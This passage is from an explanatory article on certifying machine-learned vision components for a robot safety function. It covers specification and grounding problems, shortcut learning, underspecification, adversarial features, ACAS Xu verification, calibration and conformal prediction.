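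| Invariance: moving the scene by one pixel does not change the answer | Yes, because the answer is always "no" |
| Size limit: no box is more than 10 per cent too large | Yes, because it draws no boxes |
| Sufficient condition: it reports every standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs | No |

Only the sufficient condition rules out the most dangerous detector, but engineers cannot check it directly because it defines a person in terms of legs, arms and heads. Nobody has a complete definition of a leg, or of a person, in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest more suitable languages, such as a jointed wire-frame figure that software fits to the picture, but these models still learn part of their shape from examples.

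Even the easy constraints can be wrong. Salay and Czarnecki give a height limit of 8 feet (244 cm) and say only that it holds with high likelihood. Guinness World Records has measured one man, Sultan Kösen, at 251 cm. In a paper published a year before theirs, Salay and colleagues had used 9 feet for the same example and suggested using the limit to filter out false detections. With the 8-foot limit, such a filter would remove a correct detection of someone as tall as Kösen.

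### Requirements based on human eyesight

Another reply is to use people as the standard instead of defining the category. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require that a change to a picture should not affect a vision component if it does not affect a person. They then measure how much change people tolerate.

The experiment used eight ways of altering pictures, including frost, blur, noise and changed brightness, which were chosen starting from a checklist of computer vision hazards. About 2,000 people viewed pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. There were 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each type of change, and five people judged every picture.

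To compare different changes on one scale, Hu and colleagues used an existing measure of image quality, VIF, which equals 1 when the altered picture is as good as the original. They define the visual change as

Δ = 1 − VIF,

and set it to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture. For each kind of change, a statistical test then finds the value of Δ at which people start to do significantly worse.

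For frost, the results give two requirements. A component's accuracy must not fall as long as Δ is at most 0.84, and the component must keep giving the same answers as long as Δ is at most 0.91. Checking the second requirement takes no correct labels, because it only compares the component's answers with each other. A machine can check both requirements, and they cover far larger changes than the barely visible ones in most earlier robustness tests.

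None of the 13 image classifiers they tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. For some, the loss was large. One classifier for small, low-resolution pictures dropped from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed. For others, the failure says more about the test. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points under noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass, the loss plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed zero:

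0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45

With that much uncertainty, ResNet50 could hardly have passed without a larger or more precise test. It would have had to be a percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, where it already scored 99.5 per cent.

The requirement is also relative, because it compares a component's accuracy on altered pictures with its accuracy on the originals, so a poor component can pass. In one of Hu and colleagues' worked examples, a classifier that is right in one case out of three both before and after a change in brightness satisfies the requirement.

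The thresholds apply only to the task and the type of picture in the experiment. For frost, the limit on accuracy was 0.84 with detailed photographs and 0.61 with small, low-resolution ones. The method covers single pictures, so it cannot express a requirement such as "do not lose a person between one frame and the next". It also sets no requirement for conditions where people fail, yet the robot must still stop if steam fills its cell and nobody could see the worker.

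### Requirements in human words

Mangal and colleagues try to let engineers state requirements in terms such as "wheels" and "ears". Their four-step method uses CLIP, a vision-language model that learned from captioned pictures to score how well a text fits an image.

1. They convert a concept, such as "wheels", into a direction c in CLIP's internal space by averaging CLIP's codes for several captions that mention it.
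2. They fit a matrix M and an offset d that translate the internal code f(x) of the network under test into CLIP's code for the same picture x.
3. They define the strength of the concept in the picture as the cosine of the angle between M·f(x) + d and c.
4. They write a requirement, for example that whenever the network answers "truck", "wheels" must be stronger than "ears", and a solver searches for a violation. If no violation exists in the region searched, the requirement holds throughout that region.

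The test covered 522 comparisons of this kind on a ten-class classifier with an accuracy of 96.7 per cent. Each check took seconds at most, but the requirements held only in small regions, and some of the regions without violations contained just one valid input. Many violations came from combinations of internal values that probably no real picture produces, so the problem of describing realistic inputs arises here too.

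The proofs are also limited to the classifier's last layer. They start from its internal code, so they do not show which pictures lead to that code. They are valid only if CLIP's representation of "wheels" matches what people mean by the word. Mangal and colleagues state this condition and tested it statistically, with good results for most concepts, but the translation between the two models was imperfect. For example, CLIP correctly classified one picture as a plane but classified the translated code for the same picture as a ship.

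Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose extending this approach to the whole path from an English sentence to a check that runs during operation. A language model rewrites a requirement as several precise candidates, and an engineer compares concrete scenarios and rejects the wrong readings. Software then translates the remaining candidate into formal logic. This could remove a lot of ambiguity, because the engineer has to choose between interpretations the English sentence left open. The proposal has not yet been evaluated.

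Mavridou and colleagues give the example of a small rover that must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. The logic is exact, but it contains the term "cone encountered", which the software counts as true when CLIP's similarity score exceeds 0.4. The definition of a cone is therefore another learned model with a threshold. Their method may bridge what they call the "semantic gap" between English requirements and pixels, but it leaves open the gap between intended and specified function that Burton and colleagues describe.

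Vision-language models also make mistakes, including reporting things that are not in the picture. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) proposes testing statistically for such hallucinations before using these models in safety-critical systems. An engineer who checks version B against CLIP's representation of a person would first need the results of such tests, and reason to think that the two models do not miss the same people.

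### A network that replaces a table

Some learned components imitate a function that already exists. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. To find the best advice for each encounter in a large grid, its designers scored the options in advance and stored the scores in a table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's onboard computer, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

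Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, that aircraft's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks is used.

Here "correct" has a clear meaning. Engineers can compare a network with the table at every point of the grid. They can also write general requirements in physical units, because the inputs are distances and angles rather than pixels. Unreadable weights then hinder testing much less, as Salay and Czarnecki's count of methods showed.

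Testing still covers only selected points. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about all the points in a region. Each of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is known which neurons output zero, the network is a set of linear equations that a solver can handle. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids trying them all by leaving most neurons undecided and considering a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to. Like Mangal and colleagues' solver, it searches for a violation, but it follows the calculation through the entire network.

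Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also refuted some expectations. One was that, if the aircraft were far apart in altitude, a network that had last advised a weak left turn would either repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an encounter in which the network did neither. It timed out on another property.

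A counterexample like this gives engineers an exact input to investigate. But the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked are only a partial specification, and checking them does not establish that the networks match the table everywhere. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so none shows that an aircraft that follows the advice for a minute will avoid a collision. The table also depends on assumptions, because its designers calculated it from a model of how aircraft move and from chosen penalties for collisions and unnecessary turns.

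Verification tools have become much faster since then. The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard exercise in a yearly competition, and the leading programs take seconds or minutes to answer many questions that took Reluplex hours. Image networks are harder to verify, and their size is only part of the reason. Mangal and colleagues note that existing methods mostly prove that tiny changes to the pixels leave the answer unchanged. Like the broken detector, a network can satisfy this invariance and still be wrong. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that in 2025 the European regulator EASA was still exploring whether to accept formal analysis of networks as a means of compliance.

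### A network that recommends altitudes

Collins Aerospace's altitude network, which implements a function called Recommended Cruise Level, also has a reference, because it replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. The developers can run the old algorithm on as many flight conditions as they like and compare its results with the network's, whereas developers of a pedestrian detector have no such algorithm to compare against.

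The company and the US regulator, the FAA, deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. It is rated DAL D because a pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation. The FAA recorded the agreed method of compliance in an issue paper, its usual procedure for a novel design that existing rules do not cover. Being only one part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the requirements the network had to meet.

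The FAA has also told manufacturers that it expects them to write requirements for certain characteristics of a trained model, including how closely the output agrees with the expected output, how large the error is likely to be in use, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. For the altitude function, the expected output is whatever the old algorithm calculates, and the valid inputs are ranges of physical quantities. For version B, the expected output is a box that somebody drew, and nobody can list the valid inputs, so these four requirements would be much weaker even if the developers met them all.

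### How much of the difficulty comes from learning

The specification is incomplete mainly because of the task rather than the technology. ACAS Xu and version B both use neural networks with unreadable weights, but engineers can state what the ACAS Xu networks should do and prove that they do some of it. The radar brake had roughly the same task as version B but used different technology, and it had no complete specification either. Its problem with drink cans would exist even if programmers had written every rule by hand.

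Learning makes this harder to deal with. The airbag's designers had to choose an acceleration threshold, and a reviewer could have asked what else might exceed it. Developers who train a detector never have to write down such a substitute for the real category, so a reviewer has nothing specific to question. The network will still use a substitute, which may be one that no person would have chosen.

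Machine learning also leads manufacturers to attempt tasks that they would previously have left to people. This is a good argument for Salay and Czarnecki's decision gate, which would have steered version B's designers towards the scanner unless they needed to distinguish workers from trolleys. But the gate would also count against the two aviation networks, which are among the easiest learned components to check. Conventional software can do both jobs, so developers would have to argue that it needed an unacceptable amount of memory or computing power. A better gate would also take into account whether engineers have a reference to test the network against.

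## Why learned rules may not match human concepts

A detector with no definition of a person has to rely instead on some pattern in the pixels that accompanied the label "person" in its training pictures. The second premise of the IET's argument is that such patterns may not closely match how people represent the problem. The way training works makes a mismatch likely, and researchers have documented many cases. They disagree about how large the mismatch is, and newer training methods have reduced it.

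### How training selects a rule

Suppose the developers of version B photographed only workers in yellow safety vests. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the detector has just two inputs, s for a human shape and v for a yellow patch. The patch is bright and gives the stronger signal, so a picture of a worker has s = 1 and v = 2, while an empty floor has s = 0 and v = 0. The detector computes

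score = w_s · s + w_v · v + b

and turns the score into a confidence, 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

With the loss described earlier, each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, so w_v moves twice as far as w_s. If both start at zero, w_v stays twice as large, and the vest always adds four times as much to the score as the shape does. Training might end with w_s = 2, w_v = 4 and b = −5.

| Scene | Score | Confidence | Robot (stops at 0.5) |
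|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in a vest | 2 + 8 − 5 = 5 | 0.993 | Stops |
| Empty floor | −5 | 0.007 | Runs |
| Visitor without a vest | 2 − 5 = −3 | 0.05 | Runs |
| Vest on a hook | 8 − 5 = 3 | 0.95 | Stops |

The training and test pictures contain only the first two scenes, and the detector gets all of them right. The weights w_s = 8 and w_v = 1 would give the same scores for those two scenes and the opposite results for the other two. The loss is therefore the same for both detectors. A real network must compute its own inputs from pixels, which makes the outcome much harder to predict, but its training also reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels.

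*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. It learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere.

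Such a rule is called a shortcut. It works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The network's design also affects which rules it can learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used location in this way.

Shortcuts also occur in data that nobody arranged. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a network that labelled a green hillside without animals as a herd of grazing sheep. A classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Collecting more pictures of the same kind does not reliably help,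 because cows spend most of their time on grass.

### Models that tie in testing

If several rules fit the data equally well, which one a network learns can depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and gives no basis for choosing one.

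In the two-input detector, for example, if the shape and the vest gave equally strong signals, every update would change both weights by the same amount. Any difference between the weights' random starting values would then last throughout training and determine how the detector responds to a visitor without a vest.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, and checked that they scored equally well on the ordinary test. Then they applied stress tests, which each probe one kind of behaviour, for instance by adding noise to pictures or comparing results for different groups of people. In every application, the models behaved differently from one another in these tests.

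Underspecification differs from a shortcut that the training data reward. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so any network that made full use of the training data would have used them, whatever its seed. Developers can find and remove such a cue once they suspect it. With an underspecified training process, the next run may produce a different defect, so test results for one set of weights are weak evidence of how the next set will behave in situations the tests leave out.

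The paper's results also suggest that developers can push training towards the rule they want without losing accuracy on the ordinary test, but they first have to know which rule that is and how to test for it.

### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks use patterns people cannot perceive, as well as visible ones such as vests, grass and ink. The paper started from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer.

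For two classes with the labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful even when an opponent makes the worst permitted small change δ to every picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so a network has no reason to avoid features that are useful but not robust.

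To test whether such features exist, they took a picture of, say, a dog and picked another class at random, such as "cat". They changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as "cat", then stored it under that label. To a person, the resulting collection looks like pictures of dogs, ships and frogs with random labels. They trained a new network only on this collection and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

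| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned from anything visible in the pictures would learn the wrong answer. The network nevertheless did far better than chance, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that help to identify cats in ordinary photographs.

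*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive features in this way from "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. Both are a problem for a reviewer. A network's correct answers may depend on features that people cannot see, and according to Ilyas and colleagues, as long as they do, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

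### The dispute about texture

In the best-known comparison between networks and people, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and networks classify each one. Across this and eight other experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials.

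Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, and the network ResNet-50 only 22.1 per cent. Repainting ImageNet's pictures in the styles of random paintings made texture useless as a cue. The same kind of network, trained on these repainted copies, chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The original network's preference for texture therefore came largely from its training data, where texture was a useful cue.

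Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the experiment was unfair. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and it still contained pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. A forced choice also shows which cue is more conspicuous, but a network may depend on a different cue in ordinary pictures.

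In their own test, the researchers removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Without texture, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy. It kept only 28 per cent when they cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. On the shuffled pictures, the 20 people in the study kept 76 per cent, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 per cent, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65 per cent.

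This objection is persuasive, but it qualifies the finding rather than refuting it. Older networks relied on small local shapes far more than people do, and better training closed much of that gap. Burgert and colleagues also found that the important cue depends on the field. Models for medical images rely more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a result about everyday photographs applies to a camera above a conveyor.

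### One unit, several concepts

A network can use more features than it has units (the individual numbers that each layer computes). It can store the extra features by giving each one a direction across several units, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. As a result, there is often no part of the network that stands for "person" and that reviewers could examine separately.

Three features can share two units, for example, if their directions are 120° apart:

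- helmet: (1, 0)
- trolley wheel: (−0.5, 0.87)
- wire mesh: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit responds to all three features, and the second to wheels and mesh. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two unit values by the numbers in that feature's direction, adds the results and sets a negative total to zero. If the picture contains only a helmet, the units hold (1, 0). The reading is then 1 for the helmet and −0.5, which becomes zero, for each of the other two. The next layer reads any single feature equally well. If a helmet and a wheel appear together, the reading for each is 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. If all three appear, the directions add up to (0, 0) and the next layer detects none of them.

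Training leaves this interference in place as long as the three rarely occur together, because sharing units lets the network represent more features and lower its average loss. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and the interference is usually much weaker. But the example shows how a rare combination of harmless things could cause a miss, even though each one passes every test on its own.

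*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) found mixed concepts at a larger scale. The study used a task in which people see three objects and choose the odd one out. It used 4.7 million human choices to derive 68 properties that predict what people choose, and the choices of VGG-16, an older image network, to derive 70. The human properties mostly concerned what a thing is, such as an animal or food. Far more of the network's properties concerned how things look, or mixed the two.

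One of the network's properties seemed to mean "animal", but it was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for some pictures of cages and mesh. The network may have learned a shortcut, since photographs of caged animals also show the cage. Each property summarises many units, so the mismatch is not direct evidence of superposition. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who labelled the property "animal" would be partly wrong. Mahner and colleagues also found that people and the network often made the same choice for different reasons, so agreement on answers is weak evidence of agreement on concepts.

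### Whether the mismatch is shrinking

Networks and people have a good deal in common. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found that they learn a shared set of dimensions. These were also the dimensions that best matched human brain activity. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Agreement may depend on the level of processing. *MAME*, an experiment that uses people's responses to explore which image changes they notice, found that people and models agree well on high-level features and less well on low-level ones.

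Developers can also train networks to match human judgements of similarity more closely. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) first adjusted one large model until it predicted human choices in the odd-one-out task. They then used that model's judgements of ten million sets of three photographs to retrain other networks.

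The largest gains came when the three pictures showed very different kinds of things. Before retraining, one image classifier agreed with the majority of people in 36 per cent of these cases, hardly better than a random choice among three. Afterwards it agreed in 66 per cent, slightly more than the 62 per cent reported for agreement among people. In its internal codes, lizards moved away from plants and fruit, which can have similar colours and textures, and closer to other animals. Retrained networks also did better, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on photographs that mislead most models.

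Size and general ability alone had not achieved this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large multimodal model from Google, did about as well as the better networks had before retraining, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones. That comparison dates from 2025, and Google has released several generations of models since.

More recently, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models, mostly from late 2026, on questions that people find easy. Many require looking at a picture, for example to count the mugs with no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people scored 91 per cent on the original questions, one from each family. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers kept only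 families whose original question at least three out of four people had solved, and only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

People made the most mistakes in mathematics and logic and the fewest with pictures, while the models showed the reverse pattern. Across 19 types of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly opposite. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. In 16 per cent of the models' failures, the mistake involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over.

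The boundary between easy and hard problems for a model can be unfamiliar to people. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants, which reviewers had checked for the same logic, produced 11 wrong answers in total. If models from different companies fail on the same picture, adding a second model as a check may achieve less than engineers expect.

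The gap shrinks with better models. Kelly and colleagues gave each model six tries at every question and used the results to calculate the chance that it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. For the visual families, this chance averaged 4 per cent for the weakest model and 90 per cent for the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with mathematics. For Gemini 4 Carbon, raising the reasoning effort from low to high added 42 percentage points in mathematics and symbolic tasks but only 3 in vision.

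These are large general-purpose models, while the detector in a robot cell would be far smaller and have a single task. Still, the results support a weaker form of the premise. Mismatch is common, it depends on data and training, and developers can reduce it. No study has shown how to remove it completely or how to tell from the outside that none is left.

### Non-human rules that are safe

A mismatch is not always a defect. Version A's scanner does not distinguish people from other objects. It reacts to anything that comes too close, which is the safer rule for this robot. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medical and safety-critical uses, developers may want a system to do better than people rather than copy them. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that perfect agreement with people may be undesirable because human judgement has flaws and contradictions.

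*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that the invisible patterns are useful for classifying natural pictures and that networks lose accuracy without them. It asks whether people would use these patterns too if they could see them. Perhaps they would, and a detector might use such a pattern to find a worker whom a human guard would overlook. But nobody can say when the pattern will disappear. A new lens or stronger image compression might erase it without visibly changing the picture. With the scanner, engineers can state what the rule needs in order to work and test for it.

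### Human concepts in a dangerous rule

The reverse also happens. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the classic case, a large project in the United States in the mid-1990s. The project studied whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

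Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set, a neural network gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But the project also tried a method that produces readable rules, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

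The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A system that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have corrected how the networks handled asthma, but it could not tell what else they had learned, for instance about pregnant women, so it chose logistic regression instead.

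Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients with 46 attributes each. The model adds up a curve for each attribute, plus a few for pairs of attributes, and doctors can inspect and edit each curve. It again linked asthma to lower risk. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably because those patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

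People understand every concept in this rule. "Asthma" means what a doctor means by it, and the model used it accurately. The error is in how the concept relates to the decision, because the data describe risk with the usual treatment, while the hospital needed to know the risk without it. In a talk, Caruana (2022) added that the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under normal care. Whether a learned rule is correct therefore depends on the function it serves, and cannot be determined by inspecting the model alone.

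*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to steer a car. A visualisation method indicated that the network responded to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. It is reassuring that a human driver would look at the same things, but the list does not show what the network would do on a street without parked vehicles. They are a guide to the edge of the road only where people park along it.

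### What the robot responds to

The robot's safety function F1 uses the word "person", and in version B two links connect that word to the robot's behaviour. The first is the annotators' decisions about which pictures to label "person". The second is a pattern learned in training, which correlates with the label only as long as the factory stays similar to the pictures.

Suppose the detector has learned to respond only to yellow vests. In a test set of 1,000 workers, 990 wear one, so it finds 99 per cent of them. Then contractors arrive for a month of building work, and one person in five on the floor has no vest. The detector now finds 80 per cent, although its weights have not changed. It also misses the same contractors every time, so its misses are far from random.

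Once somebody suspects that the detector relies on vests, the developers have a fairly simple remedy. They can photograph people without vests and vests without people, add the pictures to the training data, and test the retrained detector on other pictures of the same kind. They cannot do this for a cue that nobody has thought of, and a cue that people cannot see is even harder to address.

The mismatch also affects how the factory manages changes. When the maintenance team wanted to fit a slower brake, the links from F1 showed what else had to change. If the purchasing department replaces the yellow vests with orange ones, it alters the safety function just as much, but no document links the vests to the robot.

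## What probabilistic outputs mean for a required failure rate

Version B's safety function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Its developers can instead offer a test result, such as finding 999 out of 1,000 people, and a confidence for each picture. The third premise of the IET's argument, that a learned component's outputs are probabilistic, concerns this difference. According to the IET, safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system operates deterministically and that this operation is safe across all its functions. "Probabilistic" can mean at least four things, and engineers can compare only one of them with an integrity level.

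### Four meanings of "probabilistic"

| Meaning | In version B | Relevance to the integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Random computation | None, because the frozen detector gives the same output for the same picture | None |
| A score between 0 and 1 | The number that the detector attaches to each box | None until someone checks it against results |
| Calibrated confidence | Of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 per cent contain a person | Indirect |
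| An error rate over a distribution of inputs | The share of pictures of people in this factory in which the detector misses the person | Direct, after conversion to dangerous failures per hour |

Some learned components do use randomness. Language models often pick each word at random, and some networks switch off units at random to produce several answers for comparison. Developers can usually turn this randomness off, but doing so would not make the robot safer, because the detector would then miss the same worker every time.

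The error rate involves chance in a different way, because nobody knows which worker will come in next, or in what clothes or posture. The rate therefore depends on the factory as well as the detector, as in the case of the yellow vests.

### Calibration

A detector's score comes from a formula that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and nothing in the formula makes it a frequency. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that work outside their training conditions, calls a detector calibrated when its scores reflect the actual probability of being correct. The usual measure of the deviation is the expected calibration error. Developers sort N reported boxes into groups by confidence and calculate

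ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |a_b − c_b|

where n_b is the number of boxes in group b, a_b the share of them that really contain a person, and c_b their average confidence. Suppose version B reports 1,000 boxes.

| Group | Boxes | Average confidence | Share correct | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| Medium confidence | 400 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

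The error is 0.07, so the detector's confidence is on average 7 percentage points too high. The boxes contain 540 + 240 = 780 people. The error would be the same whether the pictures showed 800 people or 1,500, because the calculation leaves out people without a box.

A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless. If 30 per cent of pictures show a person, a model that outputs 0.3 for every picture has a calibration error of zero, but a robot that uses it and stops only when the output reaches 0.5 would never stop. Good calibration helps engineers choose a threshold, since they can see what they gain and lose by moving it. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) describes this trade-off for cars, where a missed object can mean that the car does not brake when it should, and a false detection can cause unwanted braking.

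### Confidence far from the training data

A detector can become more confident when it sees something unfamiliar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network, the type used in ACAS Xu, almost always becomes highly confident when an input is multiplied by a large enough number. Beyond some point, the set of neurons that output zero stops changing, and the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. The score then grows in proportion to the input, and the confidence approaches 1.

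For example, the two-input detector with score = 2s + 4v − 5 gives a bright yellow lamp with v = 20 and no human shape a score of 75. The detector's confidence that the lamp is a person then differs from 1 by about 10⁻³³. With negative weights, it would give a similarly high confidence that no person is present.

Hein and colleagues propose extra training that lowers a network's confidence on inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original classes far enough from the training data.

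The theorem explains less about cameras than it seems to. Pixel values have a maximum, so the confidence cannot become arbitrarily high, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. A foggy picture is also not especially far from a clear one in the theorem's sense of distance. Recent work mostly deals with fog and dirty lenses, which are a more ordinary problem.

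*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that calibration gets worse in changed conditions even where accuracy partly holds up. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) suggests this happens because changes in weather, light or sensors mainly alter the fine detail in a picture, which networks often use as a shortcut. Its remedy is to filter out some of that detail during training. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) instead adjusts a detector's confidence according to how unusual the detector's internal codes are compared with those for familiar data. On a driving data set with ten kinds of camera and lidar corruption, this gave better calibration than the standard corrections.

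A detector can become better calibrated without missing fewer objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from two earlier studies that recalibration can repair a detector's confidence while its accuracy still falls. In one of them, a correction improved calibration in fog, but the detector still located objects less well. Both studies set their thresholds using data from the training conditions, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new ones. Developers could recalibrate for the new conditions, but the standard methods need labelled images from those conditions, and the robot will already have been running in them for a while by the time someone has collected the images.

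### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction leaves the confidence as it is and uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a known risk. Suppose the developers of version B collect 9,999 pictures of people in the factory that were not used in training, and record the detector's confidence for each person. They sort these values and set the robot's threshold at the tenth lowest. If the next person comes from the same source, the new value is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 per cent. In general, with n examples and the k-th lowest value as the threshold, the chance of a miss is at most k/(n + 1).

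This works however poor the detector is, although a poor one will need such a low threshold that the robot hardly ever runs. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) stress that the guarantees hold for data sets of any size and require no knowledge of the model or the data distribution. They extend the method to detectors with two settings that developers must choose one after the other, such as which boxes to keep and how much to enlarge them.

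The guarantee depends on one assumption, exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. Using the detector in a new factory violates this assumption, as does a month of building work. The guarantee also applies only to the average risk across all cases, so if one worker in 2,000 crouches, the detector could miss every crouching worker and still keep its overall risk below 0.1 per cent.

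With n example pictures, the lowest risk the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so the developers would need 999,999 pictures to guarantee a risk of one in a million. That risk would still be per picture, while the integrity level sets a limit per hour.

### From missed pictures to dangerous failures

Suppose version B misses a person in 1 picture out of 1,000. At 10 pictures a second it checks 36,000 an hour, so it misses the person about 36 times for every hour someone is in view. A single miss need not be dangerous. If the designers increase the stopping distance from 2.0 m to 2.32 m, a person walking at 1.6 m/s takes 0.2 s to cover the difference, which leaves time for two missed pictures, though a third in a row would be dangerous.

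| Assumption | Calculation | Dangerous events per hour with a person in view |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 36,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 | 0.000036 |
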